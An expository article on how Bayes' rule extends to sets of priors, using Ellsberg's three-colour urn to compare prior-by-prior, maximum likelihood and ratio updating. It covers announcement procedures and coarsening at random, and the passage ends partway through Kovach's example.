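# Updating a set of priors: why Bayes' rule works for some events and not others in Ellsberg's urns

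## Sets of priors and the rules for updating them

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising probabilities after learning that an event has occurred. A person starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible cases, discards every case the event rules out, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The rule requires a single prior, but someone who knows only some of the relevant chances may have no good reason to settle on one. Decision theorists call this condition ambiguity, and a common way to model it is to let the person hold several priors at once, known as a set of priors.

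Economists and statisticians have proposed several ways to extend Bayes' rule from a single prior to a set of priors. After some events, these rules all give the answer Bayes' rule would suggest, but after others they disagree, sometimes widely. Even when they agree on the probabilities, a bet that looked best before the news can stop looking best after it. Researchers usually study these problems with urns of coloured balls, because each prior is then one possible make-up of the urn and anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

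### Ellsberg's bets

The best-known of these urns is Daniel Ellsberg's, which holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in a proportion the bettor does not know. (Ellsberg used black instead of blue.) Before one ball is drawn at random, the bettor faces two choices, each between two bets that pay 100 dollars if they win. The first choice is between a bet on red and a bet on blue. The second is between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on blue or yellow.

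Most people choose red over blue, and then blue-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. Each time they have picked the bet whose chances they know: 30 in 90, and 60 in 90. But no single probability distribution fits both choices. Preferring red to blue means

$$p(\text{red}) > p(\text{blue}).$$

Preferring blue-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means

$$p(\text{blue}) + p(\text{yellow}) > p(\text{red}) + p(\text{yellow}),$$

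and taking $p(\text{yellow})$ from both sides leaves $p(\text{blue}) > p(\text{red})$. Attitudes to money can't rescue the single distribution, because all four bets have the same two prizes and a bettor with one prior simply takes the likelier win.

The choices also break an axiom of Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 theory of rational choice leads to a single prior. His sure-thing principle requires that if two bets pay the same amount in some case, that amount should not affect the choice between them. In each of Ellsberg's pairs, the two bets pay the same on yellow, nothing in one pair and 100 dollars in the other. Changing that payoff reverses the typical preference. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, but called the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". Savage himself made these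 choices when Ellsberg presented the bets to him.

Sets of priors describe only some people's choices well. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided a budget among three assets. As in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, one asset paid out with a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities adding up to two thirds. A model of ambiguity aversion better described the choices of 42.9 percent of these people, while a single distribution with equal chances better described those of 44.8 percent.

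### The maxmin rule

Suppose the urn contains $b$ blue balls, where $b$ can be any whole number from 0 to 60. The probabilities of red, blue and yellow are then

$$\tfrac{30}{90}, \quad \tfrac{b}{90}, \quad \tfrac{60-b}{90}.$$

There are 61 possible urns, each with its own prior. A bettor who doesn't know how the urn was filled may treat all 61 as possible.

The maxmin rule uses such a set to choose between bets. It values each bet by its lowest expected payoff under any prior in the set, then picks the bet with the highest value. The rule's standard foundation is in Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986). In Ellsberg's bets, red is worth 33.33 dollars and blue-or-yellow 66.67 dollars, whatever $b$ is. Blue is worth nothing, because the urn may contain no blue balls, and red-or-yellow is worth only 33.33 dollars, because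 all 60 unknown balls may be blue. The rule therefore picks red over blue and blue-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, as most people do. It can do so because it may use a different prior for each bet. The bet on blue does worst with 0 blue balls and the bet on red-or-yellow does worst with 60, whereas a bettor with one prior has to value both bets with the same probabilities.

This may look too pessimistic. Ellsberg thought that people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without expecting the worst. But the result doesn't depend on considering all 61 urns. A bettor who felt sure that the urn held at least 20 balls of each unknown colour would value blue at 22.22 dollars and red-or-yellow at 55.56 dollars, and would still make Ellsberg's choices.

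Two of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do most of the work. One, certainty independence, requires that blending two bets with the same guaranteed prize never changes their order. The other, uncertainty aversion, requires that a blend of two equally good bets be at least as good as either of them. The urn shows why someone might want such a blend. A bet on blue is worth nothing under the maxmin rule, and so is a bet on yellow. Now let a fair coin decide which of the two bets the player gets. The chance of winning is

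$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{b}{90}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{60-b}{90}=\tfrac13$$

in every one of the 61 urns, so the coin has turned two worthless bets into one worth 33.33 dollars. The ignorance about blue and the ignorance about yellow cancel.

Strictly, their theorem is stated for a set of priors that is closed and convex, where convex means that any weighted average of two priors in the set is also in the set. The 61 urns do not form such a set. Adding all the averages doesn't change the value of any bet, because the expected payoff is linear in $b$ and so the worst case is always at one end of the range of $b$. It doesn't change the updating rules either.

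### Lower probability

An event is unambiguous, in the basic sense, if every prior in the set gives it the same probability. All other events are ambiguous. The lower probability of an event, usually written $\nu$, is the smallest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For this urn there are eight events to consider:

| Event | Balls | Lower probability | Upper probability |
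|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 60 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 to 60 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or blue | 30 to 90 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 60 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Any colour (certain) | 90 | 1 | 1 |

Four events in this urn are unambiguous: the impossible event, red, blue-or-yellow, and the certain event. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, list the same four as intuitively unambiguous, but they define the term by a bettor's preferences rather than by a set of priors.

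Lower probabilities don't add up as probabilities do. Blue and yellow have a lower probability of 0 each, and blue-or-yellow has 2/3. Mathematicians call a function of this kind a capacity: it runs from 0 for the impossible event to 1 for the certain one, and it never drops when an event gets larger. A capacity is convex if, for any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$\nu(A\cup B)+\nu(A\cap B)\;\ge\;\nu(A)+\nu(B).$$

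Red-or-blue and red-or-yellow together cover every colour and overlap in red. The inequality holds for them, since $1+\tfrac13$ is more than $\tfrac13+\tfrac13$, and it also holds for every other pair in the table.

Convexity matters because there is a second way to value a bet, Choquet expected utility, which uses the capacity directly. It starts from the worst payoff and adds each step up in payoff, multiplied by the capacity of the event that the bet pays at least the higher amount. When the capacity is convex, the result equals the maxmin value over the capacity's core, the set of all distributions that give every event at least its lower probability. For the three-colour urn, the core consists of the 61 priors and their averages. But as Gilboa and Schmeidler warn, the lower probability from an arbitrary set of priors need not be convex, so results about capacities do not carry over to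 every urn.

### Three extensions of Bayes' rule

With a single prior $P$, news that an event $E$ has occurred changes the probability of $A$ to

$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{P(A\cap E)}{P(E)}.$$

Prior-by-prior updating, also called full Bayesian updating, applies this to every prior in the set $C$ and keeps all the results. The new lower probability is

$$\nu_E(A)=\min_{P\in C}\frac{P(A\cap E)}{P(E)}.$$

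When $C$ is the core of a convex capacity there is a closed formula, which goes back to work by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern and by Jean-Yves Jaffray in the early 1990s:

$$\nu_E(A)=\frac{\nu(A\cap E)}{\nu(A\cap E)+1-\nu(A\cup E^c)},$$

where $E^c$ is everything outside $E$. The term $1-\nu(A\cup E^c)$ is the upper probability of the part of $E$ that lies outside $A$, so the worst prior puts as little as it can on $A$ and as much as it can on the rest of $E$.

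Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derived the prior-by-prior rule from a condition on choices. Suppose that after learning $E$ a person is indifferent between a bet $f$ and a sure amount $x$. Then before the news, the person should be indifferent between $x$ and a bet that pays like $f$ inside $E$ and pays $x$ outside it. Under the maxmin rule the second indifference says that

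$$\min_{P\in C}\Big[P(E)\,\mathbb{E}_P(f\mid E)+(1-P(E))\,x\Big]=x,$$

which is the same as saying that the smallest value of $P(E)\,[\mathbb{E}_P(f\mid E)-x]$ is zero. If every prior gives $E$ a positive probability, this happens exactly when the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}_P(f\mid E)$ is $x$. And that is the maxmin value of $f$ after updating each prior by Bayes' rule. The rule is still the usual point of comparison: *The Price of Relearning* (2026), which studies sets of priors that a decision maker rebuilds as data arrive, calls it classical and measures its own alternatives against it.

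Maximum likelihood updating throws most of the set away. The bettor keeps only the priors that made $E$ most probable, applies Bayes' rule to those, and forgets the others. It comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, who showed that for decision makers who fit both the capacity theory and the set-of-priors theory it coincides with an older rule for capacities. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer had developed that rule in the 1960s and 1970s:

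$$\nu_E(A)=\frac{\nu\big((A\cap E)\cup E^c\big)-\nu(E^c)}{1-\nu(E^c)}.$$

Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, uses an intermediate rule in which the bettor keeps every prior whose probability for $E$ is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the maximum across the set. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives strict maximum likelihood, and $\alpha=0$ gives the prior-by-prior rule.

The ratio rule treats lower probabilities as if they were ordinary ones:

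$$\nu_E(A)=\frac{\nu(A\cap E)}{\nu(E)}.$$

It is defined only when $\nu(E)$ is positive. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed it in 1977 as an alternative to Dempster's rule and called it the geometric rule. Dominiak and Lefort (2009), in *Unambiguous Events and Dynamic Choquet Preferences*, call the same formula the Bayes update, a name that can lead readers to confuse it with the prior-by-prior rule.

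For a convex capacity, the rules differ only in the payoff that the bettor assigns to the cases the news has excluded. Assigning the worst possible prize to those cases, and then comparing bets as before the news, gives the ratio rule. Assigning the best possible prize gives the Dempster–Shafer rule, and Pires's condition amounts to assigning the value of the bet itself. Dominiak and Lefort call the ratio rule optimistic and the Dempster–Shafer rule pessimistic, but Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, use the labels the other way round.

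Gong and Meng have a good example of how far apart the rules can land, an old puzzle about three prisoners. A, B and C are due to die, except that one of them, picked at random, will get parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard, who never lies, says "B". If C has the parole the guard had to say B; if A has it, the guard could have named either, and said B with some unknown probability $\delta$. So the probability of hearing "B" is $(1+\delta)/3$, anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, and the probability that A lives, given that answer, is

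$$\frac{\delta/3}{(1+\delta)/3}=\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

Prior-by-prior updating allows every $\delta$ from 0 to 1, so A's chance of survival ranges from 0 to 1/2. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only $\delta=1$, the value that makes the answer most probable, and gives 1/2. The ratio rule divides a lower probability of 0 by a lower probability of 1/3 and gives 0.

Both sharp answers expose A to what Gong and Meng call sure loss, because by symmetry A would have reached the same number if the guard had said "C". Under maximum likelihood updating, A's chance of living rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard says. Before the conversation, A would sell a bookmaker, for 35 cents, a ticket worth a dollar if A lives. Afterwards A would buy it back for 45 cents, losing 10 cents in every case. Under the ratio rule, A would instead buy the ticket for 30 cents and then sell it for 5. Prior-by-prior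 updating avoids sure loss here, since the range from 0 to 1/2 still contains 1/3, but A's chance, which was precise before the conversation, is vague after it.

The three rules agree when the news $E$ is unambiguous, meaning that every prior gives it the same probability $c$. Prior-by-prior updating then yields the smallest $P(A\cap E)$ divided by $c$. All priors tie for maximum likelihood, so the bettor discards none and gets the same number. The ratio rule divides the same smallest $P(A\cap E)$ by $\nu(E)$, which is $c$. Unambiguous news can still turn a precise chance into a vague one. In a clinical trial that Gong and Meng describe, a fair draw gives one of two patients treatment I and the other treatment II. Before the draw, each patient has an even chance of being the one who improves more. Once the assignment is known, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

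### Two meanings of "Bayesian on an event"

A person might want the updating rules to agree, but the more traditional demand on Bayes' rule concerns plans and involves two principles. Under consequentialism, payoffs in cases that the news rules out no longer affect choice. Under dynamic consistency, if two bets differ only inside an event, a person keeps the same preference between them after learning that the event occurred.

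With a single prior both come for free. If bets $f$ and $g$ pay the same outside $E$, the difference in their expected payoffs before the news is

$$P(E)\,\big[\mathbb{E}_P(f\mid E)-\mathbb{E}_P(g\mid E)\big],$$

which has the same sign as the difference after the news. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) credits Paolo Ghirardato with the stronger result that, under the standard axioms, no other way of updating is dynamically consistent.

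The argument fails with a set of priors, because the bettor may use one prior to value $f$ before the news and a different one to value $g$, and may use others after it. The payoffs outside $E$ help determine which prior is the worst, and the news rules out those payoffs. As Heyen describes, nobody can keep consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity all at once. Some theorists, including Hanany and Klibanoff, give up consequentialism, while Pires's rule gives up dynamic consistency. Others keep both principles but only for certain events, which is where the phrase "Bayesian on an event" needs care.

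Saying that Bayes' rule works for an event can mean that the updating rules all give the same answer when that event occurs, or that plans made before the news still stand after it. Dominiak and Lefort prove that the second property is stronger for bettors who follow Choquet expected utility. Plans survive every piece of news if and only if the bettor updates by the ratio rule and every event $E$ that the bettor might learn satisfies $\nu(B)=\nu(B\cap E)+\nu(B\cap E^c)$ for every event $B$. The rules then agree as well, but their agreement doesn't guarantee that plans survive. In an urn of 100 balls in four colours, Dominiak and Lefort find an event that is known to have probability one half and on which the three rules coincide, yet an ambiguity-averse bettor who honours consequentialism has to reverse a preference on learning that it occurred.

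## The three-colour urn: "not red" and "not yellow"

The three-colour urn is small enough to apply all three rules by hand. Suppose someone draws a ball and looks at it. The bettor asks either "Is it red?" or "Is it yellow?" and is truthfully told no. The rules agree after "not red", but after "not yellow" each gives a different pair of answers for red and blue, and which of the two colours the bettor should back depends on the rule.

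### "Not red"

In the original urn the agreement is trivial. The number of blue balls $b$ can be 0, so the lower probability of blue is 0 both before and after the news, whatever rule the bettor uses. A better test is an urn that the bettor knows holds at least 15 blue and at least 15 yellow balls. Then $b$ runs from 15 to 45, which gives 31 possible urns, and the lower probability of blue is 15/90, or 1/6.

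Every one of these urns has 60 balls that aren't red, so every prior gave "not red" a probability of 2/3. Prior-by-prior updating turns the probability of blue into

$$\frac{b/90}{60/90}=\frac{b}{60},$$

which is smallest at $b=15$, where it equals 1/4. All 31 priors tie under maximum likelihood updating, so it gives 1/4 again. The ratio rule divides 1/6 by 2/3, which is also 1/4.

The news "not red" raises the maxmin value of a 100-dollar bet on blue from 16.67 dollars to 25. The value rises by half because every prior's probability for blue rises by half, so the urn that was worst for the bet is still the worst. The bettor has learned nothing about the mix of blue and yellow. The probability of blue could now be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and tossing a fair coin to choose between a bet on blue and a bet on yellow would still double the value, to 50 dollars.

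Other updating rules agree with these three. A bettor could build a rule by attaching any fixed payoff to the excluded cases, not just the best or the worst prize. Dominiak and Lefort prove that all such rules coincide when the news meets their additivity condition, as "not red" does here. They coincide in this case because every possible urn has exactly 30 red balls, so a payoff of $h$ on red adds $30h/90$ to the expected payoff of every bet in every urn, and this can't change which urn is worst or which bet is better.

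### "Not yellow"

Now go back to the original urn, where $b$ can be anything from 0 to 60. The probability of "not yellow" is

$$\frac{30+b}{90},$$

which is 1/3 if all the unknown balls are yellow and 1 if they are all blue. Bayes' rule, applied to the urn with $b$ blue balls, gives

$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{30}{30+b},\qquad P(\text{blue}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{b}{30+b}.$$

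Red had a probability of 1/3 in every urn. Given "not yellow", its probability is 1 if there are no blue balls, 1/2 if there are 30 and 1/3 if there are 60. The probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3.

Prior-by-prior updating keeps the ranges for both colours, so the lower probabilities are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the urn with 60 blue balls, because that urn makes "not yellow" certain, and the probabilities are then 30/90 for red and 60/90 for blue. The ratio rule divides each colour's lower probability before updating, 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, by the lower probability of red-or-blue, 1/3, which gives 1 for red and 0 for blue.

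| Rule | Lower probability of red | Lower probability of blue | Better 100-dollar bet, and its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 1/3 | 0 | Red, 33.33 dollars |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/3 | 2/3 | Blue, 66.67 dollars |
| Ratio | 1 | 0 | Red, 100 dollars |

Each row has something odd in it.

Under prior-by-prior updating, the bet on red is worth 33.33 dollars after the news "not yellow", the same as before, even though the news has ruled out as many as 60 losing balls and no winning ones. Sixty of the 61 priors now give red a higher probability. The other is the prior for the urn with 60 blue balls, which gives red the same probability as before because that urn had no yellow balls to rule out. The bet's value doesn't rise because this is now the worst urn for red. If the answer had been "yellow", the bet would have become worthless. So the bettor knows before asking that the answer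 will either leave the bet's value unchanged or reduce it to zero. That can't happen with a single prior, because the value of a bet today is then an average of its values after each possible answer.

For the bet on blue, the same bettor judges by the urn with no blue balls, where "not yellow" had only a one-in-three chance. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) criticises the rule because it makes the bettor treat all priors as "equally plausible" even when some of them made the evidence very unlikely.

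Maximum likelihood updating goes wrong in the opposite direction. After learning that a single drawn ball isn't yellow, the bettor concludes that the urn never held a yellow ball. The rule rejects even an urn with 59 blue balls and one yellow, although "not yellow" had a probability of 89/90 under that urn. All ambiguity disappears, and someone who would have paid nothing for a bet on blue before will now pay up to 66.67 dollars.

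Once told that the ball is not yellow, a bettor who follows the ratio rule is certain that it is red, though the urn may hold twice as many blue balls as red ones. The rule assigns the worst prize, here nothing, to the excluded yellow balls. A bet that pays 100 dollars on red is then worth 33.33 dollars, and a bet that pays 100 dollars on red or blue is worth the same, since there may be no blue balls. The bettor therefore treats the bet on red as if it were a sure 100 dollars. In effect, the rule keeps only the urn composition under which "not yellow" was least probable, the opposite of maximum likelihood.

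Gong and Meng describe the two sharp rules in terms of lumps of probability. The bettor puts a lump of 1/3 on red and a lump of 2/3 on "blue or yellow", without knowing how to divide the second. When yellow is ruled out, maximum likelihood updating trims each lump to the remaining colours, so the whole 2/3 goes to blue. The ratio rule keeps only lumps that lie entirely within the remaining colours, so it drops the 2/3 and leaves only red. Prior-by-prior updating allows any part of the larger lump to be blue. Gong and Meng also prove that, for convex capacities, the prior-by-prior range always contains the ranges from the other two rules. In this urn, those two rules give the opposite ends of the prior-by-prior range.

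*Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (2009) finds that prior-by-prior updating is the only one of the three rules that treats a bet's good and bad outcomes alike, which is an argument for using it. Before learning "not yellow", a maxmin bettor considering the bet on blue put a weight of 0 on winning and 1/3 on losing to a red ball. Prior-by-prior updating divides both weights by their sum and gets 0 and 1. The ratio rule rescales only the weight on winning and gives losing the remainder. Maximum likelihood updating does the reverse. It divides the weight on losing by the upper probability of "not yellow", which is 1, and assigns the remaining 2/3 to winning, which is why a bettor using this rule values the bet on blue so highly.

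Some theorists have tried to settle somewhere in between. If the bettor still takes seriously every urn with at least $m$ blue balls, the bet on red is worth 33.33 dollars and the bet on blue is worth

$$100\cdot\frac{m}{30+m}$$

dollars, so the two are level at $m=15$. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* proposes keeping the priors that are still likely enough given the news. If that means at least half as likely as the best one, the cutoff falls at exactly 15 blue balls. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) instead shrinks the whole set of priors towards the ones that made the news most probable. Shrinking it by a quarter moves the urn with no blue balls to 15 and produces the same tie. A slightly harsher treatment of the unlikely urns favours blue and a slightly milder one favours red. Nothing in the description of the urn says how harsh to be, even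 though "not yellow" was three times as probable in some urns as in others.

### How the announcement came about

All these figures assume that the bettor asked "Is it yellow?". Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) set up the problem this way in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, where the bettor learns after the draw whether the ball is yellow. But someone following a different procedure could also say "not yellow", and then the calculation changes.

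An announcer could act like the host in the Monty Hall problem, where a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors and shows that the car isn't there. Here the announcer always names a colour other than red that was not drawn. If the ball is blue, the announcer must say "not yellow", and if it is yellow, "not blue". If it is red, both statements are true, and the announcer tosses a fair coin to choose between them.

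Red balls now lead to "not yellow" only half the time, so they count for 15 balls instead of 30. The probability of hearing "not yellow" is $(15+b)/90$, and

$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{announcer says "not yellow"})=\frac{15}{15+b},$$

which runs from 1/5 to 1 instead of from 1/3 to 1. If the urn happens to hold 30 balls of each colour, red stays at 1/3, while the earlier formula would have raised it to 1/2. A count over 900 draws from that urn confirms it. About 300 of the balls are red and 150 of those lead to "not yellow", as do all 300 of the blue ones, so red accounts for 150 announcements in 450.

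In the table, the lower probability of red falls from 1/3 to 1/5 under the prior-by-prior and maximum likelihood rules, and maximum likelihood now gives blue 4/5. The ratio rule still makes red certain, because the lower probabilities of the announcement and of "red, and the announcer says 'not yellow'" are both 1/6.

After "not blue", the probability of red is $15/(75-b)$, which again ranges from 1/5 to 1. So whichever colour the announcer names, the bettor goes from knowing the exact chance of red to having only a range. If the bettor had asked directly and been told "yellow", they would at least have known that the ball wasn't red.

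Both sharp rules also expose the bettor to the sure loss that Gong and Meng found in the three prisoners problem. Under maximum likelihood updating, one announcement leads the bettor to conclude that the urn held 60 blue balls, and the other that it held 60 yellow balls. The probability of red drops from 1/3 to 1/5 either way. Under the ratio rule, it rises to 1 either way.

The procedure can reverse the choice of bet even when the urn, the updating rule and the words are the same. Suppose the urn has at least 15 balls of each unknown colour and the bettor updates prior by prior. If "not yellow" answers a direct question, the lower probability is 30/75 = 2/5 for red and 15/45 = 1/3 for blue, so the bettor should take red. If the announcer with the coin says "not yellow", the lower probability is 1/4 for red and 1/2 for blue, so the bettor should take blue, which is then at least as probable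 as red in all 31 possible urns.

Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities* that the error arises because being told a fact can give more information than the fact itself. Applying Bayes' rule to the fact alone gives the right answer only if the announcement was equally probable in every case it leaves open, a condition called coarsening at random. The coin-tossing announcer violates this condition, because a blue ball always leads to "not yellow" and a red ball does so only half the time. Applying Bayes' rule to a larger set of cases, which records both the ball drawn and what the announcer would say, corrects the error and gives the figure of 15.

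Changing the coin's bias doesn't help. For "not yellow" to satisfy the condition, the announcer would have to say it every time the ball is red. But then "not blue" would only ever follow a yellow ball, and applying Bayes' rule to "red or yellow" would give red a positive probability when it should be 0. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, with two possible announcements that can both be true, the condition holds for both only if their overlap has probability 0 or 1. Here the overlap is red, which has probability 1/3. The condition holds for every distribution only when the possible announcements never overlap, as with the two answers to a yes-or-no question.

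*Safe Probability* (2016) concludes from this that ordinary conditional probabilities are "inherently unsafe" if a person doesn't know whether the alternatives to an announcement overlap with it. The person can't guarantee that the answer they give is right, though it may be. Suppose the announcer is willing to say "not red" and always tosses a fair coin to choose between the two undrawn colours. The three possible announcements overlap in pairs, yet a red ball and a blue ball each lead to "not yellow" half the time. The condition therefore holds, the probability of red is again $30/(30+b)$, and every number in the table is correct. Grünwald and Halpern show that when the announcements overlap in this pattern and each colour is possible, a fair coin is the only way to satisfy the condition.

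The three rules can also disagree after "not red". Suppose the announcer never says "not yellow", but says "not red" for a blue ball, "not blue" for a red ball, and tosses a coin to choose between the two for a yellow ball. The ball is still not red with probability 2/3 in every urn, but the probability of *hearing* "not red" is now $(60+b)/180$, which depends on the urn. In the version with at least 15 of each unknown colour, it ranges from 5/12 to 7/12. Given the announcement, the probability of blue is $2b/(60+b)$. Prior-by-prior updating and the ratio rule give blue a lower probability of 2/5, and maximum likelihood updating gives it 6/7. The three rules agreed on "not red" earlier because that answer had the same probability under every prior, and the colours alone don't guarantee this.

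### When the bettor doesn't know the procedure

Often nobody tells the bettor how the announcement came about. Suppose an announcer who never says "not red" says "not yellow" with some unknown probability $q$ when the ball is red. Then the probability of red is

$$\frac{30q}{30q+b},$$

and if $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so can this. Even an urn known to hold 30 of each colour leaves red anywhere from 0 to 1/2, which is prisoner A's predicament exactly. That bettor does at least know what to do, because blue is never below 1/2. Gong and Meng make the same point about the prisoner: offered the chance to swap fates with C, A should accept, whatever the guard's habits are. With $b$ unknown as well, no such advice is available.

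Theorists have proposed several ways to handle an unknown procedure. Lin and Payró (2024), in *Updating Under Imprecise Information*, treat it as another kind of ambiguity, so the bettor considers a set of possible sources for the signal. Their main axiom requires the bettor to choose an uncertain bet over a sure payment whenever the bet is more likely to be the better choice under every possible source.

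A bettor willing to put probabilities on the procedures can instead let the announcement itself count as evidence about them. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, model a listener who isn't sure that a signal came from the stated source and who shifts weight towards whichever source made the signal more probable. Their arithmetic is easy to follow on an urn with 30 balls of each colour. Suppose the bettor thinks it equally likely that "not yellow" answers a direct question and that it comes from the coin-tossing announcer. The direct question produces "not yellow" with probability 2/3 and the announcer produces it with probability 1/2, so hearing it raises the weight on the direct question from 1/2 to 4/7. Red is 1/2 in that case and 1/3 in the other, and the weighted average is

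$$\tfrac47\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac37\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac37.$$

Another approach is to prepare for the worst announcer. In *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues set up a game in which a quizmaster chooses the procedure that makes the truth hardest to predict, and the contestant looks for the prediction that keeps the loss as low as possible. They admit that real sources are rarely this hostile, but the limit on the contestant's loss holds for any procedure and doesn't require a guess about $q$. In the Monty Hall problem, this prediction is 1/3 for the original door and 2/3 for the other.

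When the contestant pays a logarithmic penalty for bad predictions, the worst quizmaster is one who gives each outcome the same probability after every message that allows it. In the urn, red must therefore have the same probability after "not yellow" as after "not blue". These probabilities must average to red's original 1/3, so both equal 1/3. Setting $30q/(30q+b)$ to 1/3 gives $q=b/60$. The method assumes that the contestant knows the chances of each outcome beforehand, which the bettor doesn't, but the answer for red is the same for every $b$ above 0. An announcer could follow this procedure without counting the balls. Whenever the ball is red, the announcer keeps drawing until a blue or yellow ball turns up, and then names the other of those two colours as the one not drawn. Hearing "not yellow" then gives the bettor a good deal of information about blue but leaves the probability of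 red at 1/3.

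## How news shifts weight among the possible urns

An answer about one ball is also evidence about the urn it came from, because it favors the urns that made that answer more likely. A bettor who starts with a weight on every possible urn accounts for this by applying Bayes' rule. A bettor with only a set of priors has no weights to adjust, and so has to decide separately how much the answer reveals about the urn. The updating rules differ after "not yellow" because they make this decision differently.

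Suppose from now on that the bettor always asks a direct question and hears a truthful answer.

### Equal weights on 61 urns

Take the urn with 30 red balls, $b$ blue and $60-b$ yellow, and a bettor who gives each of the 61 possible urns a weight of 1/61. If the urn with $b$ blue balls has weight $w_b$ and gives the event $E$ a probability of $P_b(E)$, its weight after the bettor learns $E$ is

$$w_b'=\frac{w_b\,P_b(E)}{\sum_c w_c\,P_c(E)}.$$

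When $E$ has the same probability in every urn, that probability cancels and the weights don't change. "Not red" is such an event, since its probability is 60/90 in every urn. The average number of blue balls therefore stays at 30, and the probability of blue rises from 1/3 to 1/2 only because the red balls have been ruled out.

"Not yellow" has probability $(30+b)/90$, so each weight is multiplied by $30+b$ and then divided by the total, which is $61\cdot30+1830=3660$. The new weight is $(30+b)/3660$, where the old one was $60/3660$. The urn with no blue balls loses half its weight, the urn with 30 keeps its weight and the urn with 60 gains half as much again. The average number of blue balls becomes

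$$\sum_{b=0}^{60}\frac{30+b}{3660}\,b=\frac{30\cdot1830+73810}{3660}\approx35.2.$$

Had the answer been "yellow", the average would have fallen to about 19.7. That is a bigger move, because "yellow" is the rarer answer.

Averaging the probability of red given "not yellow", $30/(30+b)$, over the new weights gives

$$\sum_{b=0}^{60}\frac{30+b}{3660}\cdot\frac{30}{30+b}=\frac{61\cdot30}{3660}=\frac12,$$

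and blue gets the other half. It may seem odd that red and blue come out level when the bettor now expects 35 blue balls and only 30 red. But the extremes are lopsided. With no blue balls in the urn, red is certain, whereas with 60 blue balls, blue is only twice as likely as red. A bettor who forgot to reweight, and gave all 61 urns equal weight after the news, would put red at about 0.55. The shift towards the urns with more blue balls brings that down to exactly 1/2.

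The extra blue balls do matter for a bet on a second draw. If the first ball goes back into the urn, the probability of blue on that draw is 35.2/90, or about 0.39, against 0.33 for red.

Applying Bayes' rule to the weighted average of the 61 priors, which is itself a prior with 1/3 on each colour, also gives the 1/2. So any weights that average 30 blue balls give the same answer for the ball already drawn. But what the bettor learns about the urn depends on how spread out the weights are, because the average number of blue balls rises by the variance of $b$ divided by 60. Equal weights have a variance of 310, which gives the rise of about 5.2. If the bettor knew that somebody had tossed a fair coin to pick the colour of each of the 60 balls, the variance would be 15, and the rise would be a quarter of a ball.

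A set of priors specifies which urns are possible but not how much weight each one gets, so the bettor cannot apply the formula for $w_b'$. Under prior-by-prior updating, the bettor infers nothing about the urn from the news, and under maximum likelihood updating, the bettor infers as much as possible. After "not yellow", maximum likelihood updating keeps only the urn with 60 blue balls, yet a bettor who started with equal weights would give that urn a weight of only 90/3660, or 2.5 percent.

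The drawback of inferring nothing becomes clear over many draws. Suppose each ball goes back into the urn before the next draw. Once a blue and a yellow ball have both appeared, the bettor can rule out the urns with 0 and 60 blue balls. No further draws can rule out the other 59 urns, because each gives the results a positive probability. After a thousand draws, 400 of them blue, the lower probability of blue on the next draw is still 1/90.

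### Thresholds and Kovach's urn

Most of the rules between these extremes were designed to let the bettor draw a moderate inference. Matthew Kovach's *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* studies the threshold rule that Heyen also uses. This rule keeps a prior only if the probability it gave the news is at least a certain fraction of the highest probability any prior gave it.

Kovach's example is an urn of red, blue and yellow balls with three basic priors. Each is a possible make-up of an urn with 20 balls:

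| Urn | Red | Blue | Yellow | Probability of "not yellow" | Red, given "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 9/20 | 9/20 | 2/20 | 18/20 | 1/2 |
| Red-heavy | 12/20 | 4/20 | 4/20 | 16/20 | 3/4 |
| Yellow-heavy | 2/20 | 6/20 | 12/20 | 8/20 | 1/4 |

The set also contains every weighted average of the three. A bettor who learns that the ball is not yellow and updates prior by prior gets a range of probabilities for red, from 1/4 to 3/4. A bettor who uses maximum likelihood keeps only the balanced urn and gives red a probability of 1/2.

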